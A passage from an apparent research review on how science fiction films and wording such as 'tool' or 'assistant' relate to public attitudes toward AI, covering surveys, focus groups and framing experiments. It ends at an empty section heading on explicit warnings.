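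Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news helped fans to take friendly machines seriously and to dismiss menacing ones as exaggerated. Conversation might do the opposite, because menacing machines are more fun to talk about than friendly ones. But the survey didn't record which programmes people watched or what they said to their friends. The researchers had predicted the interaction with news, but they had left open the direction of the interaction with conversation and explained it afterwards.

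A simpler explanation of the result for news is that people who watch science fiction and read about technology every day are enthusiasts who might have warmed to AI in 2020 anyway. The three interactions that the researchers tested, including one between news and conversation, together raised the share of variation that the model explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent.

### How realistic viewers find the films

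People who watch the same films equally often can interpret them very differently. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. They asked where respondents got their information about AI and whether entertainment media depicted it realistically, but not how much respondents watched.

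People who named entertainment as a source of information were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to say that it could replace human jobs or spy on people, but so were people who got their information from the news.

People's beliefs were more closely linked to whether they found the depictions realistic. The shares below come from the researchers' counts, and the last two rows leave out people without a clear view.

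| | Find AI in entertainment realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| Could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |

People who found screen AI realistic were more optimistic than the sceptics and no more frightened. They were slightly more likely to think AI could take over the world, but with groups of this size, the five-point gap could easily be chance. They were also less likely to mention jobs and surveillance. Hermann worries about this pattern, but it doesn't show that films distracted them from these issues.

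"Realistic" probably meant different things to different people. Fifty-four per cent of the respondents who rated *Her* called its AI realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films. A person who already likes the idea of an AI companion may find *Her* convincing for that reason.

Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from films, including *Terminator 2*. Participants worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. Only one thought a catastrophe was realistic. That person imagined a machine, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, destroying the world by accident while trying to optimise some product, rather than anything like Skynet.

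### Support and worry together

General questions about AI may hide mixed feelings. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about programs that generate images. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art than people who rarely watched it. But they also scored 0.21 points higher on a measure of belief that these programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. The pattern was the same for people who followed technology news.

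Frequent viewers also held opinions further from the neutral midpoint. Watching science fiction may therefore be linked more to having a definite opinion about AI than to being for or against it. Someone who has seen many stories about intelligent machines could find a new machine both exciting and threatening.

In an experiment within the survey, some respondents saw a real tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about AI images. The tweet lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points compared with seeing no tweet, and the drop was larger among people who watched more science fiction. Stories about dangerous machines might have prepared them to accept the warning. However, Brewer and colleagues tested whether the effects of four tweets varied with science fiction viewing, news habits and political ideology, and they found a clear difference only for this tweet and science fiction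 viewing. With so many tests, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 Americans similar questions about two technologies that do not exist, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and making other planets habitable. They also asked regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching science fiction, which is close to what Green and Brock call transportation. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, even though television often shows it going horribly wrong. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, for example, a man imprisons copied minds as servants. Viewers who felt more immersed were more likely to support making other planets habitable and to believe that people would develop both technologies.

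These results fit the idea that absorbing stories make a technology seem possible and interesting, whatever happens in the plot. But the researchers gave everyone who rarely watched science fiction an immersion score of zero, so the score partly measures viewing as well as absorption. Following science news predicted support and expectations for both technologies more consistently than viewing did. Fans are not always more favourable, since Young and Carpenter's survey on killer robots linked watching science fiction with more reservations about robotics.

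### Asking people whether stories influenced them

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked people directly whether stories had affected their views. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The questionnaire described four kinds of story about AI in war, adapted from Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears.

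In all four countries, people most often said that stories about dominance, in which AI makes weapons smarter and more capable, had influenced their thinking. Stories about a machine uprising came second everywhere except Japan. A third of Japanese respondents said none of the four kinds of story had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent of Indian respondents.

In the same survey, 57 per cent of Indian, 51 per cent of American and 39 per cent of French respondents said that portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulating such weapons, while 51 per cent of Japanese respondents were unsure. These figures would suggest a strong link between fiction and views on policy if people could judge such influence accurately.

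People probably can't tell how popular culture has influenced their views of AI. When asked to explain its influence, 42 per cent of American, 50 per cent of Indian, 58 per cent of French and 76 per cent of Japanese respondents said they didn't know. The questionnaire had also just reminded everyone of four kinds of story, which makes it easier to suppose that stories matter. And when someone says that a story influenced them, we can't tell from that answer whether it made them want more regulation or less.

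In their written answers, most people who gave a clear opinion favoured regulation, but few connected it with a film. One exception was a French viewer of the Swedish television series *Real Humans*, who said its story had shown why AI needs laws. Many others, especially Americans, worried that people would misuse AI or that weapons would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may influence people less than is widely assumed.

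### Why a link does not show that films change people

A link between watching science fiction and liking AI may arise because people choose programmes and films that suit their existing tastes and views, as may also happen with television and fear of crime. Statistical controls can adjust for the characteristics a survey measures, but no survey measures everything that leads someone to watch science fiction.

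Finding no link between watching science fiction and views of AI is just as hard to interpret as finding one. If films made their viewers 0.2 points less favourable to AI, but the people who chose to watch them started out 0.2 points more favourable than everyone else, a survey would find no difference between fans and other people even though the films had an effect.

The panel survey avoids some of this difficulty by comparing people's later opinions with their own earlier ones. But it measures only change over six months, not the effect of a lifetime of films. Someone frightened by *The Terminator* in 1984 would already have had that fear at the first interview, and the analysis would have held it constant. Any long-term effect should appear in the answers to the first interview, where viewing predicted only 0.04 points more support per step, too little to distinguish from chance. That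 comparison, however, is still affected by people choosing their own films.

Brewer and colleagues also measured viewing only in the first interview, so they could not check whether people who grew fonder of AI began to watch more science fiction. That would have helped to show whether viewing influenced attitudes or the reverse. Because they asked about science fiction in general, they would also have missed any opposing effects of friendly and hostile machines.

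### Easy disasters and vague utopias

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, to learn how people use films when they think about AI. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024–25, with different students.

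The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. Most surveys don't distinguish what people can imagine from what they expect, even though a person may be able to describe a robot war in detail and still think it will never happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures, which they drew from films. They described machines ruling as dictators, people fighting robots among burning ruins, or humans left with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*. About a third sometimes named a film ("Like the Matrix!") instead of describing the future, trusting the interviewer to fill in the rest.

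More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. Some of those who found the good future easier may have been expressing hope, since their good futures were not always more detailed than their bad ones. Students hoped for better healthcare, better schools and more safety, but they usually said little about how such a society would work. Many described machines that cleaned, cooked and washed the dishes, or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Only a few mentioned a film when talking about the good future.

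Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that people lack the material to picture a good society with AI because popular culture has plenty of plots about AI disasters but few about such a society. In this report's terms, the students' bad futures drew mostly on the sentient-machine picture and their good futures mostly on the assistant framing. The disasters they imagined transformed the world, but the improvements were usually small upgrades to existing gadgets.

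Films may not be the whole cause of the gap. Disasters are easier to turn into stories, and one student pointed out that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama. People might find it just as hard to describe an ideal health service or city, but the researchers did not include another topic for comparison. Asking for a "very negative" future may also have encouraged students to think of the most dramatic film they knew.

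The influence of films nevertheless extended well beyond fans. Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven had mentioned it unprompted. Some knew the plots only from jokes, friends or the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers could therefore underestimate any effect of films, because the non-viewers have absorbed some of the same stories.

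### Fiction and forecast

Policymakers have long worried that such stories mislead the public. *Science fiction fears?*, by Hughes and Kitzinger, opens with headlines about "Frankenstein foods", clones and a "Nano Robocop threat", and with officials' concern about how these affect public discussion of new technology. Vicsek and Pinter report that people in Hughes and Kitzinger's British focus groups used fiction mainly as shorthand or metaphor, and seldom as a source of facts. In a related project, which Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock describe in *Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*, focus groups put together a typical news bulletin from television pictures. The researchers then went through the transcripts again to see, among other things, how people used references to science fiction.

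Jenny Kitzinger argued from British research on biotechnology that many people interpret science fiction thoughtfully. They know that a film is not a prediction, and a frightening plot does not necessarily turn them against the technology in it. If people interpret science fiction about AI the same way, officials would be wrong to assume that everyone who mentions Skynet is ignorant about AI.

The Budapest interviews mostly support Kitzinger. Only two of the 60 students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Students usually said that films contain some truth but greatly exaggerate it. Those who thought a disaster like the ones in films could happen generally placed it 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so one-sided.

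A film can still influence people who know it is invented, as Green and Brock's experiments with stories showed. Vicsek and Pinter write that people who don't believe in the robot war may still have no other scenario to imagine. They also point out that people might dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, much as Yudkowsky complained that his listeners did. People can also easily ignore a danger that seems two centuries away.

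Vicsek and Pinter think democratic debate could weaken when people can't picture a good future with AI, because they will struggle to say what they want from it. They recommend exercises in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Their argument is reasonable, but the interviews don't test it, because the researchers didn't compare the policy views of students who could imagine a good future with those of students who couldn't.

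### After ChatGPT

In the 2021–22 interviews, students mostly thought of AI as something in the future. Several had used nothing more advanced than an assistant like Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas about it. By 2024–25 many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they based their expectations more on that experience and less on films. They also talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers.

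Some students felt that using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were. Others thought the films now looked less far-fetched, and wondered what would come next if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation. Opinions about creativity changed more clearly. Students in the earlier group often assumed that no machine would produce real art in the foreseeable future. In the later group this confidence had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already intruding on artists' work.

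Experience with AI seems to have given students more to draw on, but it did not close the imagination gap. The later group still tended to describe good futures that looked much like the present. News about AI also changed greatly in the three years between the two groups, so students might have talked differently in 2024 even if they had never used ChatGPT.

### When the helper comes to mind first

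American interviews from around the same time as the first group in Budapest had very different results. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit organisation that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, interviewed 25 members of the public for two hours each. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021) report in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* that people thought more readily of Alexa and Fitbit, a wristband that tracks exercise, than of robots taking over. They saw these devices as personal assistants that learn their owner's preferences. They rarely thought of Google's search engine or the programs that choose what appears on social media.

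The topics of the interviews probably explain much of the contrast. Vicsek and Pinter asked about life in 50 to 100 years and about extreme futures, while FrameWorks focused on programs that make predictions for the police, child welfare services and hospitals. The same person might talk about Alexa in one interview and *The Matrix* in the other. How often people mention films therefore depends as much on what they are asked as on their views of AI.

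Some of the Americans did expect robots to surpass people, but Conklin and colleagues trace this partly to a general belief that technology never stops improving. If it never stops, it seems to follow that machines will one day surpass their makers. A person could reach that conclusion without having seen any science fiction films. Others thought intelligence included creativity and emotion, and concluded that AI could never replace someone who cares for children or patients.

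Most of the people interviewed saw technology as an objective tool that its makers intend for good. When it did harm, they blamed a glitch or a "bad actor" who had misused it. They tended to welcome surveillance in policing and child protection because they assumed it would affect only criminals and abusers. Few expressed worries about a society like the one in *Minority Report*, a film in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

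People who held these beliefs still wanted the government to stop companies and individuals from using AI unethically, but they also expected technology companies to police themselves and thought users needed better training. Few saw a reason for rules about how developers design a system or what data they train it on. FrameWorks treats this as an obstacle because it set out to find what keeps the public from sharing the views of the researchers and advocates it had consulted.

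Polls find wide support for regulation among people who use AI, but these 25 interviews suggest one way the assistant framing could still affect which policies people prefer. Someone who thinks of AI as a well-meant tool may want strict penalties for fraudsters who use it but see no need to test the system itself before release.

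## Experiments with films and film images

Assigning films at random avoids the problem that fans choose what they watch, but researchers have run few such experiments on AI. Most used still pictures or reminded people of films they had already seen, and hardly any showed a complete film.

### Household assistants against film villains

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) directly compares the picture of AI as a fictional sentient machine with the picture of AI as an assistant. The experiment appears to have been part of the same March 2020 NORC survey of 1,936 American adults that Brewer and colleagues used to study science fiction viewing. If so, the two studies describe the same people and do not independently confirm each other.

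The experiment combined four text conditions with four sets of images, which made sixteen groups of about 120 people. In the social progress condition, participants read a sentence reporting that some people think AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". In the Pandora's box condition, they read a sentence reporting the view that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Participants in the other two conditions read both sentences or neither.

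The assistant images were the Siri logo and a photograph of an Amazon Echo Dot, the small speaker people use to talk to Alexa. The villain images were the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the murderous robot from an *Avengers* film. A third set showed two real, vaguely human-shaped household robots. The remaining participants saw no image.

Everyone then answered the same three questions about support for AI as in the panel survey, which again gave a score from 0 to 4 and left out safety rules milder than a ban. The texts had these results:

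| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress only | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box only | 2.41 |

Support differed significantly only between people who read the social progress text and people who read the Pandora's box text, and the difference was small (d = 0.17). Neither group differed clearly from people who read no text. Support among people who read both texts was near the middle, whichever text came first. The paper also gives an overall average of 2.65, which is higher than all four figures in the table and so cannot be the average of the same answers. The differences between groups are more useful here than the exact level of support.

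The images made no clear difference on their own. If they had no effect, about a quarter of such experiments would still produce differences at least this large (p = .25). The published statistics imply that no two image groups differed by more than about 0.12 points on average. With nearly 500 people per group, a true difference of more than about 0.25 points between those shown assistants and those shown villains is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 points.

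### Where the half-point gap comes from

Support for AI was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the social progress text and saw the assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box text and saw the villains. The gap of 0.48 points (d of about 0.57) is much larger than the effect of the texts alone. However, the two groups differed in both text and image, so the gap can't be attributed to the villains alone.

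But the two groups differed in what they read as well as in what they saw. To measure the effect of the pictures, one has to compare people who read the same text. The gap can be split into three parts:

0.48 = effect of text + effect of images + effect of the particular pairing

The texts differed by 0.18 points on average and the images by at most about 0.12. The remaining difference, at least 0.18 points, reflects the pairing of text and image and any chance differences between the groups.

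Luck probably contributed to the gap between these two groups, because they are the highest and lowest of sixteen. If neither the texts nor the images had any effect, the top and bottom groups in an experiment of this size would still differ by about 0.3 points on average. In a statistical test, the effect of the images depended on the text (p = .01), so some of the pairing effect is probably real. But the test covers all sixteen groups at once and doesn't show which pairings are responsible.

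Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture and a text reinforce each other when they convey the same message, and that a picture alone may not make clear what to think about AI. This is plausible, because someone who sees a picture of Ultron without any comment may just remember enjoying the film, while the same picture illustrates the danger when it appears next to a sentence about the end of humanity. Men and women also reacted differently to the images, although the paper doesn't report how.

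In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, the Hungarian review of research on fiction cited earlier by its English title, Pintér (2026) infers from this experiment that science fiction films could fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI. This inference goes well beyond the results, because the participants saw stills and logos rather than films, and the film images had no clear effect unless a text gave them a meaning.

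The comparison between assistants and villains was also imperfect because every participant read the same definition of AI. It described machines with thought processes like those of humans, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". That description fits HAL better than the Echo Dot, so even the people who saw the Echo Dot read about something like a sentient machine. This may have made the groups' answers more alike, but the experiment can't show how much, since no group received a plainer definition.

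### "Killer robots" and autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose their own targets are a good subject for testing the influence of films, since *The Terminator* is about such a weapon. Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty against these weapons, of scaring the public with science fiction.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation in 2013 and published the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans. Half answered a question about "robotic weapons", worded in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". In a second question, half gave their opinion of a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, and the others gave theirs of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

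The labels made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference is about six percentage points, so the name "killer robots" might still sway a few people in a hundred. But the name can't explain why a majority opposed the weapons. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) also reports that opposition was higher among soldiers, veterans and their families than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty. These groups are unlikely to have got their idea of war from films.

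Carpenter and Kevin Young then looked at films more directly in a study published in 2018, which they describe in an article for the political science site Good Authority. Respondents went through a list of hit films and franchises, several with killer robots, and marked the ones they had seen. Half did this before answering questions about autonomous weapons, so that the list served as a prime, and half did it afterwards.

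Overall, the prime had no significant effect on opinions about the weapons. However, people who had seen many of the films were more opposed than others, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Citing the journal article, Pintér adds that viewers of frightening franchises such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*.

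The link between seeing many films and opposing the weapons is a correlation, with the same problems as the surveys of fans. The order of the questions was random, so the stronger opposition among heavy viewers who were asked about the films first is better evidence that remembering the films changed their answers. This result fits the ease-of-recall account, at least for people who have plenty of films to recall. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and Young and Carpenter tested several hypotheses on the same data, so it needs repeating.

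Young and Carpenter wrote the article partly in reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in *The New York Times* that stories about killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI. They answered that such stories may influence fans, including Finn and themselves, but have no measurable effect on most people. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opinions, and more gave moral or tactical reasons.

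Whether fans are more frightened than others also depends on which machine they are asked about. Pintér reports that Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults in 2015 and found that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. Yet Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* reports that older adults who could recall more film robots were less anxious about robots, and *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* links seeing more robot films with more favourable attitudes. People may think of the Terminator when asked about a weapon and of WALL-E when asked about a household robot. None of the three studies assigned people to watch anything.

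### How to ask about a machine nobody has met

Carpenter's survey led to a dispute with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, about whether researchers should prime people at all. The dispute began with the Martens clause, a provision of the Hague Convention on the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch had argued that killer robots would offend that conscience, and Carpenter's survey seemed to support this argument.

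Horowitz asked a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar answer, with 48 per cent opposed, 38 per cent in favour and the rest unsure. Support was higher among participants who first read a scenario, for instance one in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

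In another post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter replied that leading questions will almost always change people's answers, so researchers who want to know what people think should ask plainly and let them explain in their own words. She also objected that all the scenarios favoured the weapons. She wrote that if she had primed people with robots that malfunction or slaughter civilians, Horowitz would have been the first to complain. And an appeal to conscience concerns what people think is right, which may differ from what they would accept if it kept their own soldiers safe.

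Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he wanted to know how opinion would respond once politicians began to argue about the weapons, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about the weapons, he argued, so a plain question captures a first reaction that may not last. It is also biased, because someone who hates all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy. As for the one-sided scenarios, he said some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had already found that most people were opposed, and he wanted to see whether good news about the weapons would change that.

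*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous* (2015) distinguishes questions about particular uses of a weapon from questions about the nature of the technology. Questions about uses can show which uses people accept, but they can distort a survey on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable at all. The paper warns especially about emotional primes and wording that makes a machine seem human. The phrase "killer robots" is arguably both, although Carpenter's test suggests that it did little harm.

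Carpenter is right about how to estimate the number of opponents, but finding out whether they might change their minds takes Horowitz's method. Research on films needs that method too, because only a comparison between primed and unprimed people can show that a film made a difference. It also needs the balance that Carpenter asked for. If an experiment shows people only Skynet, researchers can't tell whether a friendly machine would have moved opinion just as far in the other direction. Carpenter used both approaches, asking people for their unprompted reasons and also varying the labels.

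### An evening with a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people a whole film because a still leaves out the plot, the characters and the sustained attention, which should matter most if absorption in a story changes beliefs. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both are science fiction, last nearly an hour and a half and had the same IMDb rating, and the students found them equally absorbing.

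Afterwards, the students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do. The difference was one point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot for themselves or their relatives. That difference was 0.16 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .54), and 0.12 points two weeks later.

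Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots tended to feel that such robots suited their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links gives the size of this path:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

The film's total effect was only 0.16, so its other effects must have added up to about −0.14. The researchers suggest this may be because understanding a robot better can also put people off. For example, someone who had never thought about care robots might have clear reasons to prefer a nurse after watching the film.

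The evidence for the indirect path is weaker than the evidence for the effect on clarity. The researchers randomly assigned the films, but not clarity or the sense that robots suit one's principles, so students who already liked the idea of robot care may have given favourable answers to all the questions. The experiment was also very small, with 28 people in each group. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, of about d = 0.75, but a lower chance of detecting smaller ones, so it could have missed a sizeable change in willingness.

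*Robot & Frank* is about a helper robot, and the questions were about using one. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film about a machine that turns on its makers might have the opposite effect. They mention an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet did. They also describe research by Rapp and colleagues, in which readers used both fantastic and realistic stories to answer questions about the real world, but used the fantastic ones less. An AI thriller set next year may therefore teach people more than one set in space.

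Films of real robots can also affect opinion. Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people popular online videos of Boston Dynamics robots, which are known for running and jumping, and a video of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Watching the advanced robots changed attitudes towards future AI. Surprisingly human abilities seemed to suggest a mind more strongly than a human appearance did.

More recent film experiments are scarce. Pintér's review of English-language research up to 2025 found few experiments and no long-term studies of the effects of science fiction. It describes a 2024 study by Kumar and Rukmini in which 128 engineering students watched films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, 77 per cent expected machines to transform the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, the study didn't establish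 what the students had thought beforehand, so they may well have held these views already.

### What *The Hunger Games* taught its viewers

The best evidence that a fictional film can change political attitudes comes from experiments that had nothing to do with AI. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, studied dystopian stories, in which cruel rulers oppress people until a few of them rebel. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, a novel in which a government forces children to fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. Everyone then rated whether various actions were justified against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the average ratings for armed rebellion:

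| Participants | No story | *The Hunger Games* | Another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 adults | 13 | 22 | 24 (*Divergent*, another dystopian story) |
| 406 students | 22 | 31 | No clear rise (violent scenes from *Fast & Furious*) |
| 293 students | 24 | 29 | 23 (news of real protests in Thailand) |

The extra conditions make this a careful study. If violence on screen were enough, the car chases and fights of *Fast & Furious* should have had the same effect, and so should the news from Thailand if any story of brave protesters were enough. In the third experiment, however, the five-point difference between *The Hunger Games* and no story could have been due to chance. Jones and Paris emphasise the comparison with the Thai news, where the differences were slightly larger.

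On Good Authority, they describe the increases as seven to eight percentage points, but these are points on the 100-point scale, not a rise in the share of people who favour rebellion. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average answer was much closer to "never" than to "always". The story didn't make people trust politicians less, though many critics expect dark fiction to do so, and it didn't change opinions of peaceful civil disobedience.

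People apparently took a broad lesson from the story, that violence against tyrants can be right, without becoming gloomier about politics in general. This fits Green and Appel's observation that readers adopt a story's broad claims more readily than the details of its world. It also suggests that researchers who study AI films may be asking about the wrong attitude. *Terminator 2* shows a dangerous machine, but its heroes blow up the laboratory where engineers are developing it. The film might make viewers somewhat more willing to excuse sabotage without making them more afraid of AI, and a question about support for AI research would not detect that.

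### One more exposure after thirty years of films

The American adults to whom Bingaman and colleagues showed no picture of Skynet in March 2020 had probably come across Skynet many times before. The study therefore measured the effect of one more look, which may be very small even if the first few looks had a large effect.

Suppose the first film about a hostile machine lowers a viewer's support for AI by 0.1 points, and each further film has half the effect of the one before. After six films, support has fallen by almost 0.2 points. A seventh lowers it by less than 0.002, which no experiment could detect. A researcher who showed the seventh film to people who had seen the other six would find no effect, even though those six had lowered support by almost 0.2 points.

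Jones and Paris's data allow a rough check on this idea. Participants who already knew *The Hunger Games* rated violent action about eight points higher than those who didn't, close to the seven points that the passage and film scenes added. The scenes did not have a clearly weaker effect on people who knew the story, so in this case, at least, earlier exposure had not stopped them from having an effect. The estimate is imprecise, though, and people already drawn to rebellion may have sought out the story.

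Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of many films by multiplying a positive result by the number of films a person has seen. Bingaman and colleagues asked their questions straight after the pictures, when even a short-lived effect would be strongest. If the effect of a reminder wears off within the hour, a thousand reminders over thirty years may have no lasting effect. Appel and colleagues are the exception, since they questioned their students again after two weeks, and the effect that lasted was a clearer idea of a care robot. In *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, Jones concedes that people may not retain lessons from the media and do not necessarily act on the ones they retain.

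A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch a full film about a hostile conscious machine, one about a friendly machine or one without AI. Researchers would ask them whether AI can feel, what harm it might do and which safety rules they want, and repeat the questions some months later. To have a good chance of detecting a small effect, the study would need about 1,200 people willing to spend an evening on it. Recruiting them could be difficult, since Appel and colleagues had trouble finding motivated volunteers for a two-hour session when they needed only about sixty.

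## Experiments with words such as tool, assistant and agent

Researchers can change the wording of a text far more easily than they can get people to watch a film, so experiments on wording tend to be larger. These experiments can also show whether a description changes people's trust in AI, which the survey of Americans' metaphors could not.

Critics of the assistant framing think that people underestimate what AI might do when they hear it called a tool or a helper. If the critics are right, describing AI as something that thinks and acts should worry readers more than presenting the same facts in plainer language.

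### The same articles in two wordings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Americans with no background in computer science, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers dropped anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

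Some participants read articles about language models, and others read about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The articles were neutral in tone, and each came in two versions with the same content. To make AI sound less human in one version, the researchers replaced verbs that people associate with human activity, such as "think". They also changed sentences in which AI did something into sentences in which people used AI to do it, which comes close to turning an agent into a tool. For example, "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content".

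The human-like version of one article about language models stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". In the plain version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like article on recommendation systems called them "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain one called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

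The questions gave 13 measures of opinion, and on 12 of them the combined results for both technologies favoured the conclusion that wording made no difference. The exception, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive. These are the average changes on the three measures closest to AI risk, each on a five-point scale:

| | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Explicit warnings |
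|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Belief that AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |

The first two columns differ by only about 0.03 points in every row. The half-point drop in the first row doesn't mean the articles reassured people, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included whether people may rely on AI too much, and the second included whether they may become unable to turn it off, a more extreme claim. The comparison between columns is still fair because everyone answered the same two sets of questions.

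Wording also made no difference to whom people blamed when AI caused harm. Participants read short stories, such as one about a restaurant whose chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Readers of the human-like articles blamed the AI system and its developer as much as other readers did, although Hermann and others worry that human-like portrayals hide the people behind a system.

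### Evidence for no effect

A study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it was too small to detect one. An ordinary significance test doesn't separate these two cases, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if wording has no effect / probability of the results if it has one

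Suppose one person says a coin is fair and another says it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. They toss it ten times and get five heads. A fair coin does this about 25 per cent of the time and the biased coin less than 3 per cent of the time, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favour of a fair coin. If they had tossed it only twice and got one head, the Bayes factor would be about 1.6. Neither result gives any reason to think the coin is biased, but only the ten tosses are decent evidence that it is fair.

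Hou and colleagues counted a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. In the combined results, the factor in favour of no effect was 7.1 for loss of control, 8.0 for safety testing and 8.2 for AI's effect on society, so all three results were moderate evidence that wording had no effect. The published statistics also imply that wording is unlikely to have changed any of these answers by more than about 0.15 points.

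A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect is predicted by the hypothesis that there is one. For questions on a five-point scale, Hou and colleagues assumed that an effect, if it existed, would typically be within about half a point. When they assumed effects half that size, the evidence for no effect weakened. The factor for safety testing fell from 6.1 to 3.2 among people who had read about recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an effect of half a point, but much weaker evidence against one of a tenth of a point.

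The results are also less clear for language models alone, where the evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 measures. Among people who read about language models, agreement that people may lose control fell by 0.29 points after the human-like articles and by 0.41 points after the plain ones. The 0.12-point difference could easily be chance (p = .12), but the Bayes factor of 1.9 is too close to 1 to settle whether there is an effect. For recommendation systems the difference was 0.06 points in the other direction, so combining the two technologies could hide a small effect that exists only for language models.

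### What explicit warnings changed

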